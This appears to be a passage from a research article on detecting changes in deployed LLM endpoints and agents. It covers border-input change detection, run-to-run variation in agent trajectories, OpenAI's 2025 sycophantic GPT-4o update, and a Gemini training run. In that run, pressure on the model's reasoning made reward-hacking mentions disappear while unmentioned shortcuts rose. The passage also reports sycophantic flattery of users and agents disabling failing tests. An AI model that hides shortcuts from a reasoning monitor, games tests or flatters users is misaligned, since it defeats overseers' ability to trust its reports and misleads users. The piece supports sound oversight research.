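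When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one alarm, the probabilities stayed the same while the decoded tokens changed, so the cause was probably a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. With so little confirmation, we don't know how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many changes the monitor missed.

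### Detecting changes from the output alone

Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a change-detection method that needs only the reply. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely start of the reply.

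To see why these prompts are so sensitive, suppose that the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by $\delta$ and no other token has a real chance. At temperature $T$, the token with the higher score appears with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

When two tokens tie, $\delta$ is 0 and each appears half the time. Suppose an update raises $\delta$ to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favored token's probability rises to 50.25 percent, and detecting that change would take hundreds of thousands of replies. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995 percent, so a few replies are enough. A prompt with one clear favorite can't reveal a small change at low temperature, because the model gives the same reply before and after it.

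Exact ties for the most likely next token should almost never occur, but rounding and variation in the serving system make them fairly common. A tester finds them by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce different replies, called border inputs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found at least one border input on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints.

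In tests on deliberately altered models, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost \$2.20 a year. The closest competing method that also used only the models' replies had an AUROC of 0.88 and cost \$67.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues then checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. Each check collected three replies to each border input, usually for five inputs, and measured the replies' total variation distance from a reference set of 50. This distance averages about 0.25 if two tokens remain tied, because three replies can't split evenly. It rises to about 0.5 if the model settles on one of the two tokens, and to 1 if none of the replies appear in the reference set. The researchers reported a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four.

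Eight endpoints met this condition. One of the changes has a documented cause. According to Together AI's public changelog, on January 29, 2026 the company redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two other alarms involved a DeepSeek model that Together had redirected a few days earlier, but they occurred at other providers, so a similar swap there is only a plausible guess.

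### What these alarms reveal about behavior

An alarm from either method reveals almost nothing about how an agent now behaves. Storing the weights at lower precision could change the first token of a reply to "x" as much as retraining that makes a coding agent disable tests. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using such alarms to trigger more thorough checks.

The alarms are more useful for finding the source of a shift in trajectories. If an agent's runs change on the same day that an endpoint alarm goes off, the model is the likely cause. If the endpoint alarm doesn't go off, the developer should first check the tasks, the harness and the environment. The model could still be the cause, though, because a provider might send long coding requests to a different version from the one that answers one-token prompts.

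A fault can also affect only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. Squared MMD grows with the square of the affected share, so a fault in 16 percent of requests would produce only 2.6 percent of the squared MMD produced by the same fault in every request. The bugs reduced response quality, but there was no sign that the model was pursuing different goals.

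### How much agents vary anyway

The same agent varies from run to run, and different models vary in style. Zhao and colleagues give the broadest picture of this variation. They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks and analyzed the 27,803 that remained after filtering and keeping at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness. These are benchmark runs rather than customers' sessions. The filtering also removed intermediate checkpoints and models fine-tuned for particular tasks, which would have been the closest equivalent to a routine update.

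Zhao and colleagues calculated 318 features of each trajectory. Of these, 211 describe the sequence of actions, such as how often planning follows analysis, and 107 describe the language. Only 179 were reproducible when the same model repeated the same kind of task. Of those, 118 also distinguished models in a consistent way across tasks. For 79 of these, the model also accounted for at least 10 percent of the variation left after subtracting average differences between tasks and harnesses.

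Most of the variation in the 31 action features that passed came from individual runs, and the model accounted for between 11 and 36 percent. A single unusual run is therefore weak evidence of a new model, but a test on many runs can detect a difference even when the model's share of the variation is small. For a feature at the low end of that range, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power could distinguish two models that differ by a typical amount with about 50 runs from each. An update to one model would probably make a smaller difference, so detecting it would take more runs.

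Newer models state plans more often (a correlation of 0.42 with release date). They are less likely to write as if working alongside the reader, with words such as "we" and "please" (−0.68), and less likely to narrate their work enthusiastically (−0.53). Only planning was also associated with greater success, and Zhao and colleagues regard the other trends as stylistic drift. A developer who moves an agent to a newer model should therefore expect a distribution-shift test to raise an alarm even if the agent's goals are the same. Comparing the size of the shift with those from earlier upgrades would be more informative than comparing it with zero.

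The action labels are also noisy. A language model assigned them, and its agreement with a human annotator on 56 steps was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Almost all OpenAI models scored below average on planning, perhaps partly because OpenAI's services don't return their full reasoning. The ten groups of actions are so broad that editing the source code and disabling a failing test would probably both count as "executing", so the coding agent could start disabling tests without much effect on these features.

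### A sycophantic update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

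Standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release tests, and it went ahead because users had responded well.

OpenAI could explain the change with more confidence than an outside tester could because it knew what it had altered in training. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

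OpenAI didn't publish the conversations, so we can only infer which distribution test would have caught the problem. A kernel or classifier test could almost certainly have detected a shift from the text of the replies. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and such a test would probably have flagged all of them. Similarly, when testers felt that something was off, they were noticing a real difference that nobody had yet identified.

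Users' ratings were the wrong measure for a test of harm. If the test had defined loss as the share of replies with a thumbs-down, the sycophantic version could have counted as an improvement, much as a coding agent can improve its pass rate by disabling failing tests.

A behavior score for sycophancy would have been a better choice, especially one based on pairs of prompts. In each pair, two users would ask the same question but state opposite opinions, and a judge would record whether the model agreed with both. A model that aims to please should do this more often than one that aims to be accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version agreed with both users in 10 percent of pairs and the new one in 30 percent. About 50 pairs per version would then be enough to detect the difference with 80 percent power, which suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of such a score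 rather than a shortage of data.

The change would also count as goal-relevant, because encouraging an impulsive decision fits the aim of winning approval better than the aim of helping. This doesn't prove that the model was pursuing approval, since it could have learned an agreeable style that it used regardless of its effect on ratings.

### Shortcuts that disappeared from the reasoning

GPT-4o's test results looked good because nobody had measured the problem. Results can also look good because training has changed what a monitor can detect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which analyzed a training run that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning.

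The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of these shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

Google also did a similar run with the model's reasoning hidden from the grader, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the other run, although it is one comparison between small runs.

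The published figures don't include how often the model took shortcuts overall, so comparing possible tests requires an assumption. Suppose it took one in 10 percent of runs at the start, and that this rate rose by the same 26 percent as the features in its solutions. The runs needed for 80 percent power, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would then be:

| What the tester counts | Start of training | End of training | Runs needed from each version |
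|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 8.9% | 8.0% | About 13,000 |
| Runs with a shortcut in the solution | 10.0% | 12.6% | About 1,800 |
| Runs with a shortcut in the solution and no mention of it | 1.1% | 4.6% | About 280 |

On these assumptions, a monitor that relies on the reasoning would show a slight improvement while the problem got worse. The share of shortcuts it catches would have fallen from 88.8 to 63.6 percent, which violates the assumption behind black-box shift detection that a predictor makes the same errors before and after a change. Counting hacking-related words would be even more misleading, since a 61 percent drop is easy to detect and looks like an improvement.

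The most sensitive measure counts the runs in which the solution contains a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention. It requires a way to detect shortcuts from the solution alone, such as running a protected copy of the tests. A two-sample test on complete trajectories could in principle detect the same pattern, but it would also respond to every other change in how the model writes.

The model took shortcuts from the beginning, and the clearest change was in how often it mentioned them, so this result doesn't show that it acquired a new goal. Pressure on the reasoning also doesn't always have the same effect. OpenAI accidentally graded its models' reasoning during training, and its analysis includes evidence that this training didn't make the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees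 with that analysis.
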